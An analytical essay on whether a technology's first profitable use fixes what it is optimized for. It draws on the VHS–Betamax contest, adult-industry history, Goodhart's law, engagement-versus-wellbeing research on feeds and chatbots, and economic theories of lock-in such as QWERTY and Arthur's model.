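# Do Early Profits Fix What a Technology Is Optimized For? Home Video, Payments, Streaming, Social Media and Consumer AI

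## The claim and how to test it

Companies that build a technology usually choose a quantity to increase, such as hours of recording on a tape or minutes spent on a website, as their optimization target. One claim about how technologies develop is that the first profitable use fixes this target, which then stays the same even after the revenue comes from elsewhere. This is a claim of path dependence, meaning that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. It matters for consumer AI because the companies that sell chatbots are still working out who will pay for them. If long conversations bring in the early revenue, the claim implies that companies will keep optimizing later models for long conversations, whoever pays.

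People usually support claims like this one with a story about pornography. The news site Axios retold it in March 2026, in *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*, shortly after OpenAI dropped a plan to offer erotica to adults. Axios described the adult industry as a catalyst for home video, online payments and streaming. In its account, VHS beat Sony's Betamax format in part because Sony restricted the recording of adult material. Adult companies were among the first customers of electronic payment processors, and Frederick Lane, who wrote a book on the business of pornography, told Axios that "you can almost say that they invented e-commerce." Adult performers also sold subscriptions well before HBO and Paramount did.

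Some of this is doubtful. Hall points out in *Adult movies were not the reason Betamax really lost the video wars* that adult films did appear on Betamax, because Sony, which made the format, had no control over what other companies published on it. But even if the whole story were true, and adult films made up over half of American videotape sales at the end of the 1970s, as one often repeated figure has it, we still wouldn't know what the makers of video recorders measured. The claim needs evidence that money from adult tapes led those makers to adopt some measure of success, that they designed machines to raise it, and that they kept doing so once other buyers brought in most of the money. Axios was not trying to establish any of these points and offers no evidence for them.

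### What early customers can change

Early customers can speed up adoption, and most of the historical work on pornography concerns this effect. The historian Jonathan Coopersmith, quoted in Business Insider's *How porn has been secretly behind the rise of the internet*, credits the industry with having "successfully and quickly developed, adopted, and diffused new technologies." An American Heritage article that draws on his research says adult companies were behind some of the systems that verify online transactions and took an early lead in internet videoconferencing. If that is right, these technologies arrived sooner than they otherwise would have, but not necessarily in a different form.

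Early customers can also decide which competing standard wins. This effect can last for decades, and economists have formally modeled how a standard keeps an early lead. But the choice of standard may not change what the technology is optimized for. According to Hall, Sony and the makers of VHS machines were both trying to fit more hours of recording onto a cassette, so the industry would have pursued the same goal if Betamax had won.

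The claim is that early customers fix what a technology is optimized for. Evidence that they sped up a technology or picked its standard, however strong, does not support this claim. Much of the popular story's appeal seems to come from treating these three effects as one.

A technology's first profitable use is the earliest one whose customers pay more than it costs to serve them. People may use a technology for years before anyone pays for that use, and customers may pay for years before they cover the cost of serving them. Video recorders were first used to record television to watch later. The market for prerecorded tapes, including adult tapes, became significant only in the early to mid-1980s, according to Hall.

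Ethan Zuckerman, who worked at the web-hosting company Tripod from 1994 to 1999, described its search for income in a 2014 essay that Quartz republished. Tripod tried dozens of revenue models, including subscriptions, T-shirts and a share of users' mutual fund purchases, but "the business model that got us funded was advertising." Zuckerman calls advertising "the original sin of the web," which is close to an insider's version of the claim. But his essay also complicates the claim. He writes that many start-ups lived on what the programmer Maciej Cegłowski calls "investor storytime," in which investors pay a company to tell them how rich they will be once it runs ads. These companies could lose money as long as their audience grew, so audience growth was a target before there was any profit, and sometimes before there was much revenue. If anything fixed that target, it was an expectation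 about future money. Since companies rarely publish their profits use by use, a historical test often has to rely on the first large source of revenue, which is weaker evidence. The test should also cover who was paying before that revenue arrived.

### Four links

For the claim to hold in a particular case, four things have to be true.

The money has to reach whoever controls the design. It did at Virtual Dreams, an adult videoconferencing company that, according to American Heritage, put half of its $700,000 monthly profit into improving its interactive technology. The sale of an adult videotape, by contrast, paid the film's producer, the duplicator and the shop. It helped the recorder's manufacturer only if the prospect of watching such tapes led people to buy recorders.

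Teams need a proxy metric for revenue, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure. Revenue arrives late and depends on many things at once, so a team deciding between two designs this week needs a metric that shows a difference this week. Ziv Epstein, the first author of a study of X described in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), says that platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure.

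Designers then have to tune the product to the metric, which can happen at several levels. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a workshop of platform employees and academics, distinguishes these levels. At the top are goals for a whole company or team, such as the number of daily users. Below them are goals that a team pursues over six to twelve months, comparing its users with a group that did not receive the new features. Then come A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product for a week or two and help the company decide whether to launch a change. At the bottom is the formula that ranks individual items, for instance by the estimated probability that a user will click. An executive can announce a new goal at the top while the formula stays the same. "The company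 optimizes for watch time" can therefore be true at one level and false at another, and an annual report is not enough to establish what the ranking code does.

Finally, the claim requires lock-in, meaning that the target persists after the revenue source has gone because it is hard to change. A company may have years of data on the old metric, bonuses that depend on it and investors who expect to see it every quarter. But each case needs evidence of these obstacles, since a company can also keep a metric because it still works.

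### The rival explanation

The claim requires the effect of early profits to persist, unlike the simpler view that firms optimize for whoever pays them now. Good evidence supports the simpler view. *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms* (Christensen and Bower, 1996) found that established disk drive firms led in developing technologies of every sort, even radical ones, whenever these met the needs of existing customers. The same firms failed with simpler technologies that at first were useful only in emerging markets. Projects without customers languished for lack of resources. In an article for managers, Bower and Christensen (1995) wrote that customers "wield extraordinary power in directing a company's investments." OpenAI's retreat from erotica also fits this view, at least as explained in Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), which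 attributes it to the clearer revenue available from business customers.

While the same customers keep paying, lock-in and present revenue lead to the same behavior, so a stable target is not evidence for either. The disk drive makers' old customers were still paying them, so their apparent rigidity could have come from either. The two explanations predict different behavior when the revenue mix changes, for example when a company moves from advertisers to subscribers. If present revenue sets the target, the company should change its metrics once the new money is large enough to matter, perhaps after a year or two of reorganization. If the early target has locked in, the company should keep using the old metric to decide launches and rankings well after that, even where it costs the company money.

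Even a change in the source of revenue can fail as a test, because the new customers may reward the old metric. Advertisers pay for attention, and subscribers who use a service heavily may be less likely to cancel, so a company could switch between advertising and subscriptions and keep maximizing hours of use because doing so is still profitable. The informative cases are those where the new customers want something the old metric does not track.

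Companies may also optimize for engagement simply because it is the easiest thing to measure, regardless of early or later revenue. If so, companies with quite different business models will all adopt it and keep it. Continued use of an old metric is therefore not enough to show lock-in. The argument should also show that a workable alternative existed and that the company rejected it because of the cost of switching.

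### Proxy metrics and Goodhart's law

A persistent target would do little harm if its metric accurately reflected the underlying goal. Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that it does. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, trace the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in 1975. In the early 1970s, central banks had chosen monetary measures that had a stable relationship with inflation and begun using them to guide policy. In most cases, the relationship then broke down. The law's popular wording is Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

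The American bank Wells Fargo is a clear example. From 1998 it put more weight on selling additional products to existing customers, a strategy it called "the foundation of our business model," according to the US Department of Justice. It used the number of accounts and products per household as its proxy for success. The bank published this ratio from at least 2000 until 2016 and pointed investors to its growth as proof that the strategy worked, according to the department's statement of facts. Thomas and Uminsky report that employees under intense pressure opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts without customers' consent. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that unused and unneeded accounts had inflated the metric. The number of accounts per household had been a fair sign of a good customer relationship until branch staff had to produce that number.

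Gaming of this kind is only one way a proxy can fail. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four, including one that requires no dishonesty. A proxy can track the goal well over the usual range of cases but stop tracking it at the extremes, which is where strong optimization leads. This failure may not show up under weak optimization.

But optimizing a metric does not inevitably lead to failure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the true goal as G = M + ξ, where M is the metric and ξ is the discrepancy between the two, and considers how the expected value of G among cases where M exceeds some threshold changes as that threshold rises. In the best case, the expected value rises towards G's maximum. In the worst case, the "strong" form of the law, it falls towards G's minimum. The outcome depends on how the discrepancy behaves at high values of M, which has to be investigated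 for each metric.

Goodhart's law is not evidence for lock-in either, because it applies equally to a metric that a company adopted last month. Lock-in would make the problem last longer, because the company would find it hard to drop a metric even after it had stopped being a good measure.

### Engagement, satisfaction and wellbeing

For media platforms and chatbots, the metric is usually engagement, which is measured use of a product, such as time spent, messages sent or days active. Satisfaction is what people report when asked whether they liked an answer, a post or the service. Wellbeing is how a person's life goes over weeks or longer. The three often rise and fall together, because people tend to use things they like and to like things that do them good.

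Engagement and user satisfaction can also diverge. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The ranking algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse.

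*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that the problem would arise even if a platform's only goal were to make its users happy. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. In the paper's model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. The considered self decides whether to leave only when an item lacks that appeal.

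Suppose, with invented numbers, that the considered self wants five items on average and gains two units of value from each of those five but nothing from later ones, and that each item viewed takes time worth one unit. Without impulse, a session lasts five items and the net gain is 10 − 5 = 5. If p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, the user overruns by p/(1 − p) items on average, so p = 0.8 adds four items. The session grows to nine items and the net gain drops to 10 − 9 = 1. If the platform had instead improved its content so that the considered self wanted nine items, the session would also have lasted nine, but the net gain would have been 18 − 9 = 9. The platform's data on session length look the same in both cases. If p rises to about 0.86, the overrun reaches six items and the net gain turns negative. A user who foresees this stays away altogether, which is how the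 model explains heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

In the model, the considered self decides whether to visit. That suggests retention, the share of users who remain after a set period, is a better guide than time spent. Cunningham and colleagues report strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention, which is a point in favor of such ranking.

But people may also return to something that does them no good. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots adjusted to be more or less eager to form a relationship. Participants talked to them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding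 ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and their users more often intended to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers found no discernible difference in emotional and social health. The engagement score is a rating, so it counts here as a measure of satisfaction. Because the study fixed how often people talked, it cannot show how much they would have chosen to use each version. It does show that early satisfaction can fade while attachment grows, with no gain in wellbeing from either.

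It is harder to say how often this happens on real products. Cunningham and colleagues note that changes to ranking seldom move user satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect. The effects may be small, or the experiments may be too short and the questions too crude. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) reports little consensus even on how to define wellbeing, and treats optimizing for it over months or years as an open problem. A company that wanted to optimize for wellbeing instead of engagement would have to decide whether to launch a change after a week or two of testing, long before it could know whether the change had improved wellbeing.

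## Home video, 1975–1988: adult films and the victory of VHS

Sony introduced the Betamax, the first compact and reliable video recorder for the home, in 1975. The Victor Company of Japan (JVC) followed in 1976 with VHS, a similar machine that used a different cassette, so neither could play the other's tapes. Betamax and its licensed versions, together known as Beta, took 58% of the market in 1975–77, according to *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992). VHS overtook Beta in 1978. Beta's sales kept growing until 1984, but the market grew much faster, and by then VHS was outselling Beta four to one. Sony released its first VHS machine in 1988, according to Smithsonian magazine.

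People who think pornography decides the fate of technologies cite the contest between VHS and Betamax more than any other. It is also a useful test of the wider claim about early profits, because there is good evidence of what the makers were trying to increase and when they started.

### Recording time and picture quality

Both machines descended from the U-matic, a cassette recorder that Sony developed with JVC and JVC's parent company, Matsushita, and launched in 1971. It cost $2,000 and weighed 27 kilograms, and households did not want it. IEEE Spectrum's *The VCR Story* (1988) describes how Sony and JVC then tried to make a smaller, cheaper machine. They agreed to use half-inch tape but disagreed about the cassette. Masaru Ibuka, Sony's founder, tossed the employee handbook onto a table and told his engineers to make a cassette smaller than that, with room for at least an hour of color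 video. At JVC, Yuma Shiraishi drew up a matrix of requirements in 1971 that included more than two hours of recording, because films and sporting events typically lasted two hours.

These two aims were hard to reconcile. A cassette's recording time is T = L/v, where L is the length of the tape and v is the speed at which it moves through the machine. A smaller cassette holds less tape, unless the tape is thinner. Lowering v makes the picture noisier because the recorded tracks have to be narrower. The machine wraps the tape around a spinning drum, and heads on the drum record slanting tracks one after another. At half the speed, the tape advances half as far between tracks, so each track can be only half as wide and gives a weaker signal on playback. To get more hours, a designer had to accept a bigger cassette, thinner tape or a noisier picture.

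JVC chose a cassette about 30% larger than Sony's. The VHS heads swept across the tape more slowly, at 5.8 meters per second against 7.0 for Betamax, which tends to add noise. JVC's engineers made up for this by boosting some frequencies more than others before recording. The remaining difference was small. Hall puts the horizontal resolution at 250 lines for Betamax and 240 for VHS. Enthusiasts recommended Betamax because of such figures, but hardly anyone in the mass market could see the difference, according to IEEE Spectrum.

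Distributors cared much more about playing time. RCA, then a leading American seller of televisions, had been developing its own recorder and gave 200 of them to customers in early 1974 as a market test. It concluded that a recorder needed at least two hours of playing time to succeed. When Sony demonstrated the Betamax that September, RCA judged its own design inferior and abandoned it, but would not adopt Sony's because the Betamax played for only one hour. Matsushita raised the same objection in December. Sony gave in and released a two-hour machine in March 1977. According to Hall, this change cut the resolution to 240 lines, the same as VHS, so Sony lost its measurable advantage in picture quality.

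In February 1977, RCA asked Matsushita for a machine that "could record a football game," which meant at least three hours. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers, who in two months doubled the recording time to four hours by halving the width of the tracks and slowing the tape. Cusumano and colleagues report that JVC's staff opposed the change and called it a "bastardization" of VHS because it worsened the picture. JVC did not sell such a machine under its own brand until 1979. In its company history, Panasonic, as Matsushita is now called, also attributes the longer recording time to consumers' desire to record full-length broadcasts of American football.

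The resulting race is easy to follow in the dates that Cusumano and colleagues compiled.

| Date | Longest Beta recording | Longest VHS recording |
|---|---|---|
| May 1975 | 1 hour | not yet on sale |
| October 1976 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| March 1977 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| October 1977 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| October 1978 | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| March 1979 | 4.5 hours | 4 hours |
| August 1979 | 4.5 hours | 6 hours |

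People bought video recorders mainly to record television. Waterman, in *Prerecorded Home Video and the Distribution of Theatrical Feature Films*, notes that surveys consistently found this to be the machines' main use. Tape sales were consistent with the surveys. American dealers bought 10 million blank cassettes and 2.6 million recorded ones in 1979, and 57 million blank cassettes and 9.5 million recorded ones in 1983.

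Machines that could play films but not record sold badly. CBS, the American broadcaster, had tried to sell a player for films on cassette, but consumers were not interested. Videodisc players started at about $200 and recorders at $300, yet recorders outsold them by more than ten to one, and RCA stopped making its player in 1984. Discs also offered far fewer titles, which could explain part of the gap. Still, if watching bought or rented films had been the main attraction in these years, a cheaper machine that did only that should have sold better.

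### How VHS won

Recording time helped VHS, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Sony caught up with the two-hour machine in five months and passed the four-hour one within a year and a half. Cusumano and colleagues give more weight to how the two companies treated potential allies. Sony began preparing its factories for the Betamax before approaching other companies about a common standard, so prospective partners had little say in the design. At first it also refused to build machines for other companies to sell under their own names. When Hitachi asked for a license in July 1975, Sony turned it down, saying the Betamax was not yet perfected, though it seems to have been holding out for Matsushita.

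Because JVC was a much smaller company, it invited other manufacturers to help refine VHS and supplied finished machines to those that could not yet make them. By the end of 1976 it had recruited Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi as well as Matsushita, and most of the big European brands followed. Matsushita then invested heavily in factories. In 1978 the VHS group could make 126,000 recorders a month, compared with 65,000 for the Beta group. Price also mattered. Sony later agreed to supply Zenith, an American television maker, but in 1977 Zenith was paying $100 more for each machine than RCA paid Matsushita.

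Tape rental came later and greatly widened VHS's lead. In the United States, sales and rentals of recorded cassettes roughly doubled every year from 1982 to 1986. Shops concentrated on VHS because most of their customers owned it, which gave new buyers a reason to choose VHS and shops a reason to stock more of it. Zenith switched to VHS in 1984. Cusumano and colleagues think that rental kept Beta from surviving as a second format, but that VHS would probably have won in the long run without it.

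Economists call this a network effect. A recorder is worth more to its owner when more people have the same kind, here because more tapes are available for it. Ohashi (2003), in *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, estimated the effect and found it significant. For every year from 1981 to 1988, Park (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies*, attributed at least 70% of the difference in sales between the formats, measured on a logarithmic scale, to VHS's network advantage. In the early 1980s that advantage came mainly from the expectation that VHS would grow faster.

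These estimates explain how VHS's lead grew better than how it began, because the first starts in the year VHS moved ahead and the second starts three years later. But Ohashi also found that Beta would likely have dominated the market in 1985 if Sony had introduced its machines aggressively at the start. If that is right, Sony could have won by selling recorders differently, even with the same films on the shelves.

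### What adult films contributed

Much of the evidence on adult videotapes comes from the historian Jonathan Coopersmith. According to American Heritage's summary of his findings, adult tapes reached American shops in 1977, a year before regular Hollywood releases. They made up more than half of all recorded tapes sold over the next few years, but their share had dropped below a quarter by the mid-1980s. Other figures suggest the share may have been well below a quarter. Waterman gives adult films 14% of the wholesale volume of recorded cassettes in 1983, compared with 67% for cinema features. In a dealers' survey reported by the Los Angeles Times (1987), adult tapes made up 12.7% of 1986 video sales at shops that carried them.

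Adult films' share of the market fell, but the business itself did not shrink. Coopersmith (2000), in *Pornography, videotape and the Internet*, describes this as the usual pattern. As a technology matures and prices drop, adult products become less important relatively but not absolutely. A rough calculation is consistent with this. Adult films' half of the recorded cassettes that dealers bought in 1979 would have been worth about $38 million at wholesale, and their 14% of the 1983 total, if that share refers to value, comes to $56 million. The share also did not keep falling. A trade magazine's estimate in the 1990s, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Adult Video Revenue Is Put at $4.2 Billion a Year*, put adult titles above 25% of all video revenue, though the newspaper noted that this was higher than most estimates.

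Coopersmith found the same early concentration elsewhere. A business reporter wrote in 1978 that it was an open secret that sex was the biggest market for camcorders, though their makers preferred to talk about culture and sport. On Minitel, the French online service that preceded the web, between a third and a half of early traffic was sexual. In both cases, other uses later grew and the adult share declined. The camcorder evidence is one reporter's impression, and the Minitel figures measure traffic rather than profit. Even if accurate, these findings show only who bought or used the technology first. American Heritage does not identify any feature of a camcorder or Minitel terminal that resulted from demand for adult material and that later users were stuck with.

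The dates don't rule out the story that adult films decided the contest between VHS and Beta, since adult tapes went on sale in 1977 and VHS took the lead in 1978. For the story to be true, though, adult films would have to have been much easier to find on VHS. An adult-industry figure quoted in Computerwoche recalled that the industry was "putting movies on both VHS and Beta." Sony had a policy against pornography, but it covered only material that Sony produced itself, according to Patchen Barss, whose book on the subject is the main source for Digital Trends' *Does porn still have the power to push new tech*. Hall suspects that the story began with a misunderstanding of Sony's rules for its tape duplication service. A film company that Sony turned away could go to an independent duplicator.

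Adult film companies may still have preferred VHS. Digital Trends says they did because the tapes ran twice as long, and that everyone else preferred it for the same reason. If so, adult companies were one more group of customers who wanted the longer running time that RCA had wanted since 1974.

Recorded tapes of any kind could also have swayed only some buyers. Cusumano and colleagues cite figures showing that three-quarters of American video recorder owners in the late 1970s bought no recorded tapes. Some of those owners may have borrowed or rented tapes, and some may not have wanted to tell a surveyor what they bought. Even so, it seems unlikely that a minority of buyers, choosing between two formats that both offered adult films, outweighed Matsushita's factories and RCA's shops.

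The best argument for the importance of adult films is that they helped the home video market survive while it was small. In 1979, fewer than 1% of American households owned a video recorder. Barss argues that adult customers were willing to pay high prices for machines and tapes, which kept the business viable for everyone from manufacturers to local rental shops. Hollywood studios, meanwhile, were holding back their films for fear of piracy. There was a precedent in home movies. After the Second World War, American camera shops quietly rented out stag films, and a government report found that these encouraged people to rent or buy projectors and screens.

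This argument is plausible, and probably stronger for the shops than for the manufacturers. In 1977 shops had little to rent besides adult films, and as late as 1985, 83% of the shops in the dealers' survey carried them. If adult customers did keep the first shops open, they helped build the rental trade that later drove Beta off the market. But the rental trade helped VHS because more people already owned VHS machines, and it would have helped Beta if Sony had been ahead.

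Adult tapes seem to have been less important to the manufacturers. Even if adult titles were half of recorded cassettes in 1979, they were only about a tenth of all the cassettes that American dealers bought that year. That share understates their audience, since people could rent or lend a tape many times, but it suggests that most early owners had some other reason to buy a machine. Recorders also brought in far more money than recorded tapes. In 1981, American dealers spent $1.3 billion on recorders and $270 million on recorded cassettes of every kind.

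### Whether the early money fixed a target

Makers of video recorders earned money from adult films only indirectly, when someone bought a machine to watch them. Such a buyer may have paid a high price for an early machine, but the maker received the same amount whatever the buyer planned to watch, so the sale gave it little reason to design for adult films in particular.

The makers tuned their machines to a measurable target, hours per cassette, even at the expense of picture quality. That target could not have come from adult revenue, because JVC wrote down its two-hour requirement in 1971 and RCA ran its market test in 1974, years before adult tapes went on sale. Both companies were thinking of films and sport. No one has shown that adult tapes left behind a design target when their share of recorded tapes later fell. A design built around adult viewing might have been a cheap playback-only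 machine, and machines of that kind failed.

Recording time is a better candidate for a target that an early use fixed permanently. The makers' profits can't be broken down by use, but their first large source of revenue was people who wanted to record television. Even in this case, the makers chose the target for the customers they expected, before they had sold them anything.

Manufacturers also kept pursuing longer recording times. By the mid-1980s many people were using their recorders to watch rented films, for which two hours was usually enough, but by 1988 both formats offered between five and eight hours. This could be lock-in, but it could equally be a response to customers who were still paying for long recordings. Surveys still found that time-shifting was the main use, and in 1983, 40% of owners never used prerecorded tapes. Because revenue never shifted to people who had no use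 for extra hours, the evidence from home video can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Later improvements in picture quality count somewhat against lock-in. Makers sacrificed picture quality for recording time in 1977, but improved it once heads, tape and signal processing allowed. By 1988 the best machines of both formats could resolve between 400 and 500 lines. According to IEEE Spectrum, Sony and JVC gave up full compatibility with their own earlier recorders to reach that resolution.

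## Theories of lock-in, 1985–2005

Economists began to debate lock-in seriously because of the typewriter. The top row of letters on a computer keyboard still starts with QWERTY, as it did on typewriters in the 1870s, although nothing in a computer requires it. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) tried to explain why, and the layout became the standard example of an early choice that outlasts the reasons for it.

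### The QWERTY keyboard

The QWERTY layout began as a way to reduce jamming. In 1867 Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a machine whose typebars struck the paper from below, where the typist couldn't see the result. If a bar stuck, the machine printed the same letter repeatedly until the typist lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent the next six years rearranging the keys by trial and error to make the bars clash less often. Remington, the arms manufacturer, took over production in 1873 and finished the layout. The machine cost $125 and sold slowly. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s.

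Jamming soon stopped being a good reason for the QWERTY layout. Rival manufacturers built machines that kept the print visible, and some had no typebars. Two of these, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with an "Ideal" keyboard, which had one row of ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving to QWERTY, and over the next decade the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer it too.

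David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which teachers adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. The typewriter became part of a system that included the typist's memory of the keys, a condition he calls technical interrelatedness. The system also had economies of scale, because each QWERTY machine in an office made QWERTY training more useful, and each trained typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase. The investment in training was also hard to reverse. Since manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply and typists could not easily relearn them, manufacturers adapted to typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm. David concluded that competition had driven the industry too early into "standardization on the wrong system."

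### Arthur's model

Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models this kind of process mathematically. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each permanently chooses technology A or B. Before anyone has adopted either, half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each adoption adds 0.1 to that technology's value for everyone who arrives later. These numbers come from a version of the model in Douglas Puffert's survey *Path Dependence*.

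Suppose a people have already chosen A and b people have chosen B. A newcomer who prefers B will nevertheless choose A if

8 + 0.1a > 10 + 0.1b, or a − b > 20.

Once either A or B leads by more than 20 adopters, both groups choose it, and its lead can only grow. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* shows that, in general, the critical lead is the initial difference in value divided by the benefit from each earlier adopter.

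Until one side reaches that lead, people choose their own favorite, and the gap between A and B moves up or down by one with equal probability. The gap eventually reaches 21 in one direction or the other, after an average of 21², or 441, adopters if anyone who is indifferent sticks with their favorite. When A is ahead by x, its chance of winning is (21 + x)/42. A lead of ten, which could arise purely from the order in which people arrive, therefore gives A a 74% chance of taking the whole market.

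Small subsidies won't undo the result. When A is a hundred adopters ahead, someone who prefers B would need a subsidy of more than 8 units to choose it, and the required amount rises by 0.1 with each new adopter.

In this version, neither technology is better overall. In another version, everyone has the same preferences. A is worth 10 to the first adopter, and its value rises by 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and rises by 0.3. The first person picks A, and so does everyone after that. If a hundred people had all chosen B, they would have received a total value of 1,885 instead of 1,495.

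Six years earlier, Arthur's working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) had described a case much closer to the claim about early profits. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time. By the time those conditions change, users and the equipment around them have adapted to the technology. Arthur thought this was the most common situation in practice, and he suggested treating it as a run of adopters of one kind followed by adopters of the other. With the numbers above, 21 early customers who prefer A are enough to make every later customer choose A, even if all the later customers prefer B.

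### Objections and replies

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to its best-known rival, the keyboard August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David had cited wartime US Navy experiments in which faster typing on Dvorak's keyboard supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis eventually found a copy of the Navy study at an organization that promotes the Dvorak keyboard.

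*Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes flaws in a Navy experiment that compared the Dvorak and QWERTY keyboards. Fourteen typists who switched to Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while 18 who received more training on QWERTY gained 28%. But the study used the first and last test scores for the Dvorak group, and averages of the first four and last four for the QWERTY group. Using the average of the first four tests as the starting speed, instead of the first score, was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. According to Earle Strong, who later compared the keyboards for the US government, the Dvorak keyboard's inventor, August Dvorak, had run the Navy experiment himself.

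Strong's results favored QWERTY. Ten government typists trained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old speed. He then trained them further alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the Dvorak group improved more slowly.

Liebowitz and Margolis are clearly more convincing about retraining, but David's history holds up rather well. They showed that typists on other machines also set speed records, and they argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on any keyboard. As Puffert points out, they gave no evidence that manufacturers did so while QWERTY was taking over, whereas David showed that independent teachers were teaching QWERTY. Puffert also reports an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. Studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put the difference at 2% to 6%.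 Historical events probably did determine the layout, then, but the loss of efficiency is too small to justify changing it.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis objected more broadly to the word "wrong" and distinguished three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm, as when a country settles on one side of the road for driving. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time, or a better outcome was never attainable at a reasonable cost. Only the third involves an error that someone could have remedied, because people knew enough to do better and had a feasible way to do it, but the market still went wrong.

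Liebowitz and Margolis expected such errors to be rare because anyone who sees one coming can profit from preventing it. In Arthur's second example, a company that owned the rights to B could pay the first adopters to accept it and recover the money from later ones. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for inferior products that continued to dominate experimental markets and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

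Puffert replied that buyers of a new technology rarely know what it will be worth once many others have adopted it, so nobody can steer the market to the better outcome, and a bad choice can persist even when everyone behaves sensibly. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, called the critics' reasoning circular because they assumed that markets would correct any failure, then took the lack of a correction as a sign that nothing had failed. He added that a change can benefit society without being profitable for any one firm.

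The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David accepts that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. The claim about early profits requires only that a target persists because changing it is costly. Whether anyone made an avoidable mistake is a separate question, which matters mainly for deciding how to respond.

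### Standards and objectives

A bigger difficulty is that David and Arthur explain why a standard lasts, not why an objective does. Sholes arranged the keys to prevent jams. By the late 1880s, typewriter companies were holding public contests to prove that their machines were fast, but they kept the QWERTY layout. VHS likewise remained the standard as its makers changed what they were trying to improve.

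Arthur's model depends on feedback that a company's internal target usually lacks. A keyboard gains value when other people use the same one, but managers who judge a website's new features by page views gain little when another website's managers do the same. They can also switch to a different measure without asking anyone's permission. Without that feedback, something else has to hold the target in place.

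*Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares an organization's internal communication channels and codes to long-lived equipment. On this view, a metric could work like a machine that a company has already paid for. But economists mostly studied other things. Heffernan, in a paper on path dependence inside firms, notes that much of the literature had focused on whole industries adopting inferior standards, and less on firms' own rules and routines. Most theories that do concern objectives come from organizational researchers.

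### Customers, niches and founding conditions

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that organizations respond to whoever supplies the resources they need to survive. Christensen and Bower applied this idea to investment in their work on disk drives. In 1985, for example, engineers at Seagate, which made 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers, built prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive, and the marketing staff showed them to the company's main customers. Those customers wanted more capacity at a lower cost per megabyte, which the small drive didn't offer, so managers shelved it. New companies sold small drives to makers of portable computers, who cared more about size, weight and power consumption. When Seagate began selling 3.5-inch drives in 1988, it sold them mostly to its old desktop customers.

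This is close to a theory of optimization targets, because each group of customers judged drives by its own measure and manufacturers adopted the measure of the group they served. But it is still a theory of present revenue, in which the first customers have influence only while they keep paying. It also implies that established companies will be slow to look for new customers, so a change of target often comes from a new company.

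In *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (1998), Daniel Levinthal studied technologies rather than firms and compared a technology moving into a new use to the formation of a new species. The users in each niche favor certain traits, and the money available there determines how fast those traits develop. In his example of wireless communication, Heinrich Hertz needed equipment that could detect electromagnetic waves in a laboratory. Wireless telegraphy required signals that traveled a long way, and radio telephony required a continuous wave that could carry a voice.

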